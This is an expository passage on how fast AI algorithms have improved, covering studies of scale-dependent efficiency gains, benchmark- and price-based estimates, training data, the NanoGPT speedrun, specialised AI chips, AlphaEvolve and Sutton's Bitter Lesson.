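Their explanation for the missing factor is scale dependence. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read, whereas a transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at many sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters to 20 or 30 million. In each case, the loss fell with compute *C* along a smooth curve:

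$$\text{loss} = 1.9 + \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

The 1.9 is the loss that no model can remove, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. When the two losses are equal, the transformer's compute is proportional to the LSTM's compute *C* raised to the power of 0.067/0.093, or 0.72. The gain *f*(*C*) therefore grows as *C* to the power of 0.28, so it nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. The gain was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4.

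By contrast, a transformer without the later components in the table above had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's, so these components save about the same fraction of compute at any scale.

The other scale-dependent change was a new rule for using extra compute. A developer can use it to train a larger network or to train on more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of it for a larger network. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times more compute would train a network 29 times larger on 3.5 times more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that network size and the amount of text should grow about equally, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate this.

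Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much compute the newer rule saves. Under this formula, the rule saves nothing at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but reduces compute by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, and by a factor of about 18 at 10²⁴ FLOP. These figures assume that developers followed each rule while it was current, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

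Extending the curves to the compute of 2023 gives these totals:

| Source of the gain | Factor at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 |
| Balancing network size and text | 3.7 |
| Everything else | 2.6 |
| Total | 3,360 |

On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better training text, many small inventions or errors in their own curves could explain the remaining 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and 22,000.

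These results also mean that a yearly rate of algorithmic progress partly reflects growth in compute. The compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so developers kept moving to larger scales, where the transformer had a larger lead over the LSTM. Measured efficiency would have risen every year after 2017 even if nobody had invented anything after the transformer.

### One series of models, two rates of progress

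The rate also depends on the old method used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a mixture-of-experts transformer needs half as much compute as an ordinary transformer at any scale. In a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, the gain over ordinary transformers is therefore always twofold, and yearly progress is zero. The gain over LSTMs rises by 63% a year, because LSTMs fall further behind as compute increases.

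Both rates are correct. The comparison with ordinary transformers is more useful to a developer choosing a method today, because they would not be considering an LSTM.

At small scale, the transformer's advantage is modest, and so is the total gain from algorithms. For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law gives over a decade. This figure excludes better training text and better tokens because their estimates are so uncertain. Including their factors of 3 and 1.68 would raise the gain to about 100-fold, more than Moore's law gives.

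### Extrapolating from small models

The total of 3,360 depends on the curves holding for training runs more than 10,000 times larger than the experiments, which stopped below 10¹⁸ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues ran the final experiments in three days on eight V100 GPUs, chips that Nvidia introduced in 2017.

They tested how much the total depends on the gap between the two exponents. Making the gap 25% larger or smaller, while requiring the curves to match the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Without that requirement, the total ranges from 17 to more than 2 million. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every variation.

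Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic and doubts that the scale dependence seen in tiny models must continue in large ones. Its article describes an earlier version of the study, in which the total exceeded 20,000 at 10²³ FLOP. The total later fell to 3,360, partly because the revised calculation is for a smaller amount of compute.

LSTMs may also perform better than these results suggest. Researchers spent years learning how to choose the settings for large transformers, and hardly anyone did the same for LSTMs. If better LSTM settings exist, the gap is smaller than measured. The study stops in 2023, so it leaves out most of the progress in post-training, the later stages of training that teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

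### Estimates from benchmark scores

Other researchers have estimated progress from how well finished models do on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They assumed that

$$\text{capability} = k \ln(\text{training compute}) + b$$

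where *b* represents the quality of the developer's methods. To find *k*, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation contains several sizes that Meta trained in the same way, so differences in capability within it should come from compute alone. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of *e* to the power of 0.297/0.168, or about 6, each year.

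The result depends heavily on *k*. The yearly factor is 4 with the value from the Llama 2 models alone and 20 with the value from Llama 3.1. If compute adds less to capability, the calculation attributes more of the observed improvement to better methods. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50. They also assume that *k* is constant, which rules out scale dependence.

In December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published an even higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It measures how quickly the compute that other developers need to reach a capability falls after someone first reaches it. The author used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and an index of ten benchmarks for models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of the index, the author fitted a line through the models that set new records for low compute and calculated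 a yearly rate of decline. The median rate was 16× per year, and an average weighted by the author's own judgement was about 60×.

Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because followers know that the goal is possible and can train on text generated by the leading model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of the abilities of a larger one, BERT, with 3% of the compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT would not exist.

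The rates at the individual levels range from about 2 to about 30,000. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, one of Ho's co-authors on the benchmark study, said such results were "screaming at you that your method is not reliable". He also suspected that two models with unusually high compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, explained the high average. When the author left them out, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 while the median stayed at 16. Shah then withdrew that objection but still thought the method overstated progress, because developers increasingly tune their models for benchmarks.

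Their forecasts differed less than the argument suggests. Shah expected the compute needed to match a leading Chinese model of September 2025 to fall roughly 13-fold within a year. The MIRI author's overall expectation was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between 2 and 200.

An Epoch AI article gives a guess that algorithms become 10 times more efficient each year, with a range of 2 to 50, but calls the number hard to believe. Almost six years separate OpenAI's GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, so a factor of 10 a year would make the later model's methods about a million times more efficient, even though the two designs are not that different.

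### Better training data

Better training text could explain part of that million, since most of these estimates count any saving that does not come from compute. Strictly speaking, better text is an input to the training algorithm, not an algorithmic improvement, although the programs that select the text are algorithms. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) argues that most of the measured gain comes from data. Beren saw 2022 to 2024 largely as a period of scaling up, with real changes of method becoming more important afterwards.

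Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. The earliest collection has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest comes from a copy of much of the web, filtered by a program that predicts which pages will improve a model.

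They then trained small models on combinations of recipe and text, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each. Losses on different texts are not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. At the largest budget, the newer text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

Together, the two improvements saved much less compute than the product of their separate savings, which would be a factor of 44. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. They call the two kinds of progress mostly independent because adding a separate effect for each explains 88% of the variation in test scores. That result is about test scores and doesn't mean that the savings in compute multiply. If both separate factors are measured from the 2019 versions, better text alone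 accounts for a factor of 12, and the newer recipe raises that to 15, a further factor of only 1.25.

The experiment probably understates the value of the recipes. Patel and Han point out that much research on model design has gone into keeping very large training runs from failing, which doesn't help a small run. They also suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little room for useless text, while a large model may do better with more text of lower quality. The results also depend on the choice of tests. Models trained on a 2020 collection that included scientific papers, computer code and patents did worse than those trained on the Reddit pages, perhaps because the tests contained ordinary English questions.

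### Prices and working time

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measures the cost of running models rather than the cost of training them. It multiplies the prices that companies charged between April 2024 and November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark. The price of reaching a fixed score on science and mathematics tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

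To find the part due to algorithms, they removed two other causes of the price decline. Competition can lower prices without technical progress, so they used only open-weight models. Any company can download and offer these, so their prices should stay close to the cost of the hardware. They then divided the decline by the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about 3 a year.

The remainder covers more than a reduction in operations. Gundlach and colleagues say that it can include better training data and small models that learned from large ones. It would also include programs that use a larger share of a chip's peak performance, because these lower the price without changing the hardware. Prices fell 31-fold a year for models with the highest scores on the science test, but only 1.7-fold for those with the lowest. Meanwhile, the cost of running the newest and best models rose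 3- to 18-fold a year, because they are larger and use more tokens to reason.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) measured progress by how long people took to complete tasks. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their professions, some with one of 13 language models and some without. Time per task fell by about 8% for each year later a model was released, and by 6.3% for each tenfold increase in training compute. Compute grew four- to fivefold a year, about two thirds of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so it accounts for roughly half of the yearly saving. Merali's own estimate is 56% from compute and 44% from algorithmic progress.

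The 44% covers all improvement that came with later release dates and not from compute, so it includes better training data. Compute also rises with release date, so their effects are hard to separate with only 13 models. The workers were faster with newer models, but the quality of their work hardly changed from one model to the next, even though the models' own unassisted work kept improving.

The estimates of yearly progress look less contradictory next to what each one measured:

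| Estimate | Yearly factor | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.6 | Compute for small models to reach a test score, 2019–2025 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1 | Compute to reach a loss, extrapolated to large models, 2012–2023 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | Compute to reach a loss, from published results, 2012–2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3 | Price of running a model at a fixed score, 2024–2025 |
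| Ho and colleagues | 6 | Compute behind the most capable models |
| MIRI | 16–60 | Compute to catch up with earlier models, 2023–2025 |

Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that have costs halving every six to eight months: Epoch AI's figure for pretraining, the price study, and a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Pretraining compute and the price of running a finished model can fall at different speeds, so the two studies do not confirm each other.

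### Contests on fixed hardware

In a contest where everyone uses the same chips, none of the progress can come from better hardware. The best-known contest of this kind is the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in May 2024. Competitors use eight H100 GPUs and try to train a model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed body of text in the shortest time. The starting point was a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trained a copy of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters.

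| Date | Record time |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes |
| October 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| March 2026 | 1 minute 26 seconds |
| June 2026 | 1 minute 17 seconds |

*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives the record times up to October 2025. A group called Recursive set the latest reported record of 77.34 seconds, down from 79.7, according to a post that Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026) reproduces. Training is therefore about 35 times faster on the same hardware. It became 15 times faster in the first eight months and only a little over 2 times faster in the next seventeen.

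Training time depends on more than the number of operations. Some records came from new ways of adjusting the parameters or from a better network design, which reduce the training needed. Others came from engineering, such as doing part of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles faster. A separate track excludes most of the engineering by counting training steps instead of time and allowing changes only to the optimiser and a few related settings. In May 2026, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* reported that an AI agent had cut that track's record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. The company's agents had used about 14,000 GPU hours on some 10,000 trial runs.

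The list of records omits those trial runs. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, and warned that the list shows only the ideas that worked. For example, djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, describes dozens of failed experiments before a small change to the network cut the record by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds.

In March and April 2026, OpenAI ran a contest that fixed the training time instead of the target. Competitors had ten minutes on eight H100s to train the best model they could fit into 16 megabytes, according to the rules on Mintlify. This tests what a better method can do with a given amount of compute, rather than how quickly it can reach an old target, as in the speedrun.

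Outside the contests, chips and methods improve together. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), estimates that training the full-size GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and that he can now train a better model for about $73. That is a 600-fold reduction in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. If the computation a dollar buys grew about 1.3-fold a year, as estimated earlier, the remaining improvement is roughly 1.9-fold a year, some of it from better use of the chips.

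METR also cautions that a method which helps a model of 124 million parameters may not help one a thousand times larger. Some methods do carry over. Muon, an optimiser that first appeared in the speedrun's third record, has since been used to train two large Chinese models, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, according to 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*.

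## How chips decide which AI algorithms succeed

The NanoGPT speedrun, in which everyone trains on eight H100s, also favours methods that suit that chip. A better method could lose because it runs best on another kind of chip. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that AI research as a whole has the same bias. She says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

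Her argument goes like this:

1. An idea needs several things at once to succeed, including chips that run it quickly and software for programming them. Missing one of them is enough to make it fail.
2. Researchers mostly have to use the chips that exist, because a new one costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop.
3. Ideas that suit those chips therefore produce good results sooner, and more researchers take them up.
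4. A good idea that suits no existing chip looks like a bad one, so success is weak evidence of merit.
5. Special AI chips widen the gap, because companies design them for methods that already have users. Hooker cites an estimate that a chip pays for itself only if its use lasts more than three years.

Running two rival methods on two kinds of chip could test this by showing whether the winner changes. When Wald and colleagues searched their ocean data, the ray program won only on the card with RT cores. In AI, this test is usually impossible because the second kind of chip doesn't exist. Hooker admits it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, so most of her evidence is historical.

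### Neural networks before GPUs

Hooker's main example is the neural network. According to her, researchers invented backpropagation, the method used for the backward pass in training, in 1963, reinvented it twice by 1988, and combined it with convolutional networks in 1989. Most of the field accepted deep neural networks only about two decades after that.

Hooker blames the CPU, which has to fetch its data through a single channel and is slow at multiplying large matrices. Engineers did build chips for neural networks in the 1990s, but each redesign needed expensive custom silicon and there was no consumer market to pay for it. GPUs had that market because people bought them for games, and Hooker calls their later use for neural networks a fluke. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. She writes that another group did the same task a year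 later with two CPU cores and four GPUs. (That group's own paper describes three machines with four GPUs each, still a tiny fraction of Google's hardware.)

Neural networks needed more than better chips, though. In 2012 AlexNet also needed some new training techniques and 1.2 million labelled photographs from a collection that first appeared in 2009.

The story also supports only the part of Hooker's argument that says a good idea can lose for decades. It doesn't show that a worse idea can win and stay ahead. Her example of that is symbolic AI, which relied on rules that people wrote by hand and suited Lisp, but symbolic AI eventually lost its lead despite the Lisp machines.

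### Why the transformer suits a GPU

An LSTM must finish one token before starting the next, while a transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once. For *N* tokens, each represented by *d* numbers, a layer of an LSTM takes roughly *N* × *d*² operations, and a transformer's attention step, which compares every token with the others, takes roughly *N*² × *d*. If *N* and *d* are both 1,000, each needs about a billion operations, but the LSTM must do them in 1,000 consecutive steps, which leaves most of a GPU's arithmetic units idle. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, gives parallel processing as a main reason for the design.

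With 16,000 tokens, the attention step needs 16 times as many operations as the LSTM layer, so the transformer loses some of this advantage on long texts.

Chips weren't the only reason the transformer won. It also needed far fewer FLOP than the LSTM in Gundlach and colleagues' tests. Chips could have influenced that result indirectly, if researchers tuned the transformer more because it was quicker to train.

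### Changing the algorithm to fit the chip

Attention is an example of how programmers adapt a method to a chip. The chip calculates a table of scores, one for every pair of tokens, turns each row into shares that add up to 1, and uses the shares as weights to average information about the tokens. For a text of 1,024 tokens, the table has about a million scores. The usual program writes this table to the GPU's main memory and reads it back.

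*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) presented a way to avoid storing the table. This is difficult because turning a row of scores into shares requires the total of the whole row. The program works through the table in blocks that fit into the fast memory next to the arithmetic units, keeping a running total for each row and rescaling earlier results whenever the total changes. The backward pass needs the table again, so the program recalculates the scores.

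They timed one forward and one backward pass of attention on an A100, with the medium-sized version of GPT-2:

| | Usual program | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billion FLOP) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Data moved to and from main memory (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Running time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention computes the same result as the usual attention program, apart from rounding, with 13% more arithmetic but in less than a fifth of the time. The usual program needs at least 20 milliseconds just to move its data, because the A100's memory can move only 1.5 to 2 terabytes a second. In the identity for running time, FlashAttention slightly increases the operations needed but uses a much larger share of the chip's peak speed. By the strict definition, then, it is not an algorithmic improvement, though it is one of the most useful recent advances in AI software. Whole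 GPT-2 models trained about three times faster with it, and *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, reports a speedup of 2 to 3 times over standard programs.

Other researchers had already reduced the arithmetic by skipping or approximating parts of the table. Dao and colleagues note that many of these methods ran no faster than ordinary attention on a GPU, because their inventors had counted FLOP and ignored the time spent moving data to and from memory. Few people adopted them. Some were faster than FlashAttention on texts longer than about 1,000 tokens, and more of them might have succeeded on a chip with faster memory.

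Sometimes developers change the model as well as the program. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek designed a language model around the 2,048 H800 chips it used for training. Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, to comply with export rules.

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only about 37 billion for each token, so training takes about 250 billion FLOP per token. The largest Llama 3.1 model uses all of its 405 billion parameters and takes 2,448 billion. Each mixture-of-experts layer in DeepSeek-V3 sends a token to 8 of 256 "experts", which are separate blocks of parameters, with 32 on each of eight servers. Chips in the same server exchange data about four times as fast as chips in different ones, so Zhao and colleagues made the model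 choose experts from at most four servers per token. A token then crosses the slower network between servers at most four times instead of eight. The speed of that network therefore affects which experts the model uses, and the restriction can rule out an expert that would have suited the token better.

Zhao and colleagues also invented an 8-bit number format for sending data between chips. In tests on models of about 7 billion parameters, it was more accurate than the standard 8-bit formats. They didn't use it because the H800 converts numbers to and from the format slowly, which could add 50 to 100% overhead to communication. This is better evidence for Hooker's argument than most of the historical examples, because the same people measured the format's accuracy and then dropped it for a reason unrelated to accuracy.

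### Building the chip to fit the algorithm

Google started using its own AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), in 2015. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the chip's grid of 65,536 circuits, which each multiply two 8-bit numbers and add the result to a total. In Google's own tests, the chip ran neural networks 15 to 30 times faster than a CPU or GPU of the time.

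At that time, simple layered networks and LSTMs made up about 90% of the neural-network work in Google's data centres, and the transformer did not exist. Google has since trained its transformers on later TPUs, because transformers also consist mostly of matrix multiplications. The company is still adding designs, with four new TPU systems in a single year (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*).

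Groq, an American start-up, originally designed its chips for convolutional networks, according to Tom's Hardware's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal* (2026), but they also suit text generation. Reading the parameters takes most of the time in that task, and each Groq chip has a small amount of very fast memory. Nvidia bought the company's assets for $20 billion in December 2025. Its Groq 3 racks entered full production in August 2026 (Avcıoğlu, *Nvidia begins production of Groq AI racks after $20B purchase*, 2026).

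A rack of 256 Groq chips has 128 gigabytes of this memory, less than half of what a single Rubin GPU has in its slower main memory. Nvidia therefore uses GPUs to read the user's input and Groq chips to write the answer. It claims that the two together produce 35 times as much text per megawatt as its previous GPUs alone. The combined system also uses newer GPUs, so the comparison doesn't show how much the Groq chips contribute.

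Etched, another American start-up, went further and announced in 2024 a chip that would run only transformers. Etched (2026) says that it now has a working chip, over $1 billion in signed contracts and a first product that customers are testing. *Etched lands SK Hynix investment after betting on custom AI inference chips* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a valuation of $10.3 billion. The company's announcement gives no speeds, so there is no public evidence yet for its main claim, that specialising in transformers is worthwhile.

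Taalas, a Toronto start-up, built the most specialized chip. Its HC1 permanently stores the parameters of one language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, in the wiring of the silicon. The chip doesn't have to load them, so it avoids the wait for memory that slows other chips. Taalas claims about 17,000 tokens a second for one user. AI Central's *Hardwired* compares this with about 1,900 on chips from Cerebras, the previous leader for this model.

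The speed has some outside support. Tom's Hardware Italia's *Un nuovo chip demolisce le prestazioni di Nvidia H200* reports almost 20,000 tokens a second for simple questions in Taalas's public demonstration, and 15,000 to 16,000 for harder ones. But Taalas acknowledged at launch that rounding the parameters to 3 and 6 bits made the model's answers somewhat worse than on a GPU, so the speed comparison is between answers of slightly different quality. AMD agreed in August 2026 to buy Taalas and expects to complete the deal in the fourth quarter, according to *AMD Buys Startup Taalas To Bake AI Models Straight Into Silicon* (Lilly, 2026).

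### What a fixed design would lose

These chips differ in how much of the algorithm they fix:

| Chip | Fixed in the circuits | Still changeable |
|---|---|---|
| RT core | One kind of tree and the search through it | The scene, the rays and the colours |
| TPU | Matrix multiplication | The network's design and its parameters |
| Google's reported "Frozen v2" | Part of the design of its Gemini models | Probably the parameters |
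| Taalas HC1 | One model's design and parameters | Small add-on adjustments |

Google's engineers reportedly expect the Frozen v2 chip to produce 6 to 10 times as many tokens per watt as the company's latest TPUs (James, 2026, *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip with Gemini's architecture*). An earlier version would have fixed the model's parameters as well as its architecture, so Google appears to have given up some efficiency to be able to update the model.

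The bounding volume hierarchy, the tree used in ray tracing, was 38 years old when Nvidia built it into a circuit, while the transformer was only seven when Etched announced its chip. An RT core is also a small part of a GPU that can do many other things, so a better tree would make only that part useless. ETN's *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea*, a Finnish article, compares the Taalas chip to a video decoder and describes it as suited to products whose task rarely changes. A video format stays the same for years because it is an agreed standard, but developers replace language models every few months.

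A Taalas chip would lose its value even if the next good model were an ordinary transformer. Llama 3.1 8B was already 19 months old when the HC1 appeared. Taalas says it can now adapt the chip to a new model in two months by changing only two metal layers (Financial Express, *Taalas HC1 AI chip hype explained*, 2026). Larger models would also need many chips. The 8 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 8B fill a chip of 815 square millimetres, close to the largest that manufacturers can make. At the same density, DeepSeek-V3 would need about 84 such chips.

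A chip built for transformers in general would lose less, and how much it lost would depend on the replacement. Mixture-of-experts networks still use attention and matrix multiplication, but they need fast links between chips. Zhao and colleagues calculate that sending tokens between experts limits DeepSeek-V3 to about 67 tokens a second for each user on a network that carries 50 gigabytes a second per chip. On Nvidia's racks, which link 72 GPUs at 900 gigabytes a second, the limit rises to about 1,200. These limits are theoretical, but they show that these networks gain more from better links than from faster arithmetic.

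State-space models differ more from transformers. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in 2023, keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it with each token, so its computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, while that of standard attention grows with the square of the length. The first version made poor use of tensor cores. For Mamba-2 (2024), Gu and Dao simplified part of the model so that they could rewrite its main calculation as matrix multiplications, and they reported that its core ran 2 to 8 times faster than Mamba's. Nvidia has since released language models that mix Mamba layers with attention.

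Etched's June announcement lists Mamba among the models its systems run. Yet Schilling (2026), in *Etched und der spezialisierte KI-Chip*, describes the chip as the transformer architecture cast in silicon. If both are right, the circuits must be less specialised than that description suggests, though they may still run Mamba slowly.

### Are programmable chips enough?

The obvious objection to Hooker is that most AI chips can run any program, so someone with a new idea only has to write new code. Programmers even use TPUs for work unrelated to AI, such as the calculations on encrypted data in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). Neural networks themselves succeeded on chips that were not designed for them.

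Hooker replies that a chip can run a program and still run it slowly. The general units of an H100 peak at about 67 trillion FLOPS with 32-bit numbers. Its tensor cores peak about 15 times higher with 16-bit numbers, but only algorithms that use matrix multiplication can run on them. The real gap is often smaller, because memory limits both kinds of program.

Her example is capsule networks, an image-recognition design from 2017 meant to handle rotated objects better. Their layers pass information back and forth in several rounds, which runs reasonably well on a CPU but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. Paul Barham and Michael Isard, the Google researchers who reported this in 2019, also blamed software, because programmers tune the standard libraries for a few common operations. Better software could fix that part without a new chip. Capsule networks may also not have been a very good idea, but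 their slowness makes that hard to test.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the concern that specialised chips will lock in transformers and hold back text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in several rounds instead of writing one token after another. Text diffusion is a weak example, because text diffusion models are usually transformers and run on the same chips.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can influence chip design too. It recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of hardware before that hardware is widely available, which gives chip makers a reason to build it. So far the makers of unusual chips have more often had to adapt to the transformer. The start-up Extropic designed its Z1 chip, which computes with bits that switch at random, for a different family of models. Extropic's *Z1T* (September 2026) presented transformer-like models for the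 chip, because so much of the demand is for transformers. The company claims more than a hundredfold gain in energy efficiency over GPUs.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has improved both algorithms and chips. A person gives it a starting program and a way to score the results automatically. Language models propose changes to the program, the system runs and scores each new version, and the best ones become the starting points for further changes.

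AlphaEvolve's best-known result is an algorithm for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices. The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and also works for matrices of complex numbers. Across 54 matrix sizes, it improved on the best known method for 14 and matched it for 38, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). A programmer can apply the 48-multiplication method to large matrices by treating them as 4 × 4 grids of blocks and repeating this inside each block. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns involves six such levels, so it takes about 12% fewer multiplications than with Strassen's method.

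This is an algorithmic improvement in the strict sense, but it has had little effect on AI. Such methods need fewer multiplications but more additions and more complicated movement of data, and tensor cores have the ordinary method built in. AI developers therefore almost always use the ordinary method. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) is even further from practice, since it concerns how the number of steps grows for extremely large matrices.

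The system's more practical results came from fitting programs to chips. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system made a GPU program for FlashAttention up to 32.5% faster. The system also found a better way to divide the large matrix multiplications in Gemini into smaller ones. This sped up that part of training by 23% and cut total training time by 1%, so by Amdahl's law that part had taken only about 5% of the time.

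AlphaEvolve also removed unneeded bits from the design of a TPU circuit for matrix multiplication, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google had included the change in an upcoming chip. The same article reports that a change to the software that assigns work to Google's data centres recovers otherwise unused computing capacity, equal to an average of 0.7% of the company's total. That gain comes from neither a better chip nor a method with fewer steps. Outsiders can't check these figures for Google's own systems, though they can verify the 48-multiplication method by working through the algebra.

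## Whether AI algorithms can keep improving without more computing power

AlphaEvolve found its improvements on chips that Google already owned. If AI systems could keep finding such improvements, AI might keep getting better even if the supply of chips stopped growing. That depends on how heavily new algorithms rely on growing compute. The best-known essay on the subject is by Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error.

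### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use computation had been the most effective by a large margin. Chess researchers spent years writing human understanding of the game into their programs, but the computer that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on searching very deeply through possible moves. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs that did far more computation. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

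Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who build their own knowledge into a method improve it quickly. But over slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it perform better.

Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" is about which algorithms work best as compute grows, much as merge sort is faster once lists get long. He doesn't argue that algorithms are unimportant, as people sometimes think. Search and learning are algorithms, and he recommends building in the "meta-methods" that let a program discover patterns for itself. He also wrote that if the available computation were constant, using human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance. His lesson therefore gives little reason to expect progress to stop when compute stops growing, though researchers might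 have to go back to relying on human knowledge, which he criticises.

### Why better algorithms might need more chips

Researchers also use compute to find out which algorithms work. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that more compute lets them run more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for the final training runs of its models, and 90% for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

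The argument that algorithmic progress would slow without more chips has three premises:

1. Researchers have to test new methods, because theory rarely predicts which ones will work.
2. A test is informative only if it is nearly as large as the training runs in which developers will use the method.
3. Extra researchers, whether human or AI, cannot make up for a shortage of tests.

If all three are true, a fixed stock of chips allows only a fixed number of useful tests each year. Researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so each later one would need more tests, and progress would slow no matter how many researchers there were.

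### What past inventions cost to develop

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute researchers used to develop the methods in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each of 36 pretraining innovations, he added up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it, and he recorded the peak speed of the chips.

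| Innovation | Compute for the experiments (FLOP) | Speed of the chips (trillion FLOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to cut text into tokens (2016) | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer (2017) | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way to rescale numbers between layers (2019) | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| ZeRO, a way to divide a model's parameters, and the other numbers needed to update them, among the memories of many chips (2020) | negligible | 50,000 |
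| FlashAttention (2022) | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |

The experiments in the transformer paper ran on one machine with eight GPUs. A single H100 at 40% of its peak speed could do the same amount of arithmetic in about 28 hours.

Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no FLOP. Most of these carry out a calculation more efficiently without changing the result, so the researchers didn't need to train a model to check that it still worked. They still needed chips to measure the speed, and ZeRO needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s. The premise that researchers must test new methods therefore holds for nearly all the innovations, but some tests require very few FLOP.

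Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a strict limit on compute. About half would have been possible with the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half with eight H100s, the hardware used in the NanoGPT speedrun. He concluded that limits on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls on chips were unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

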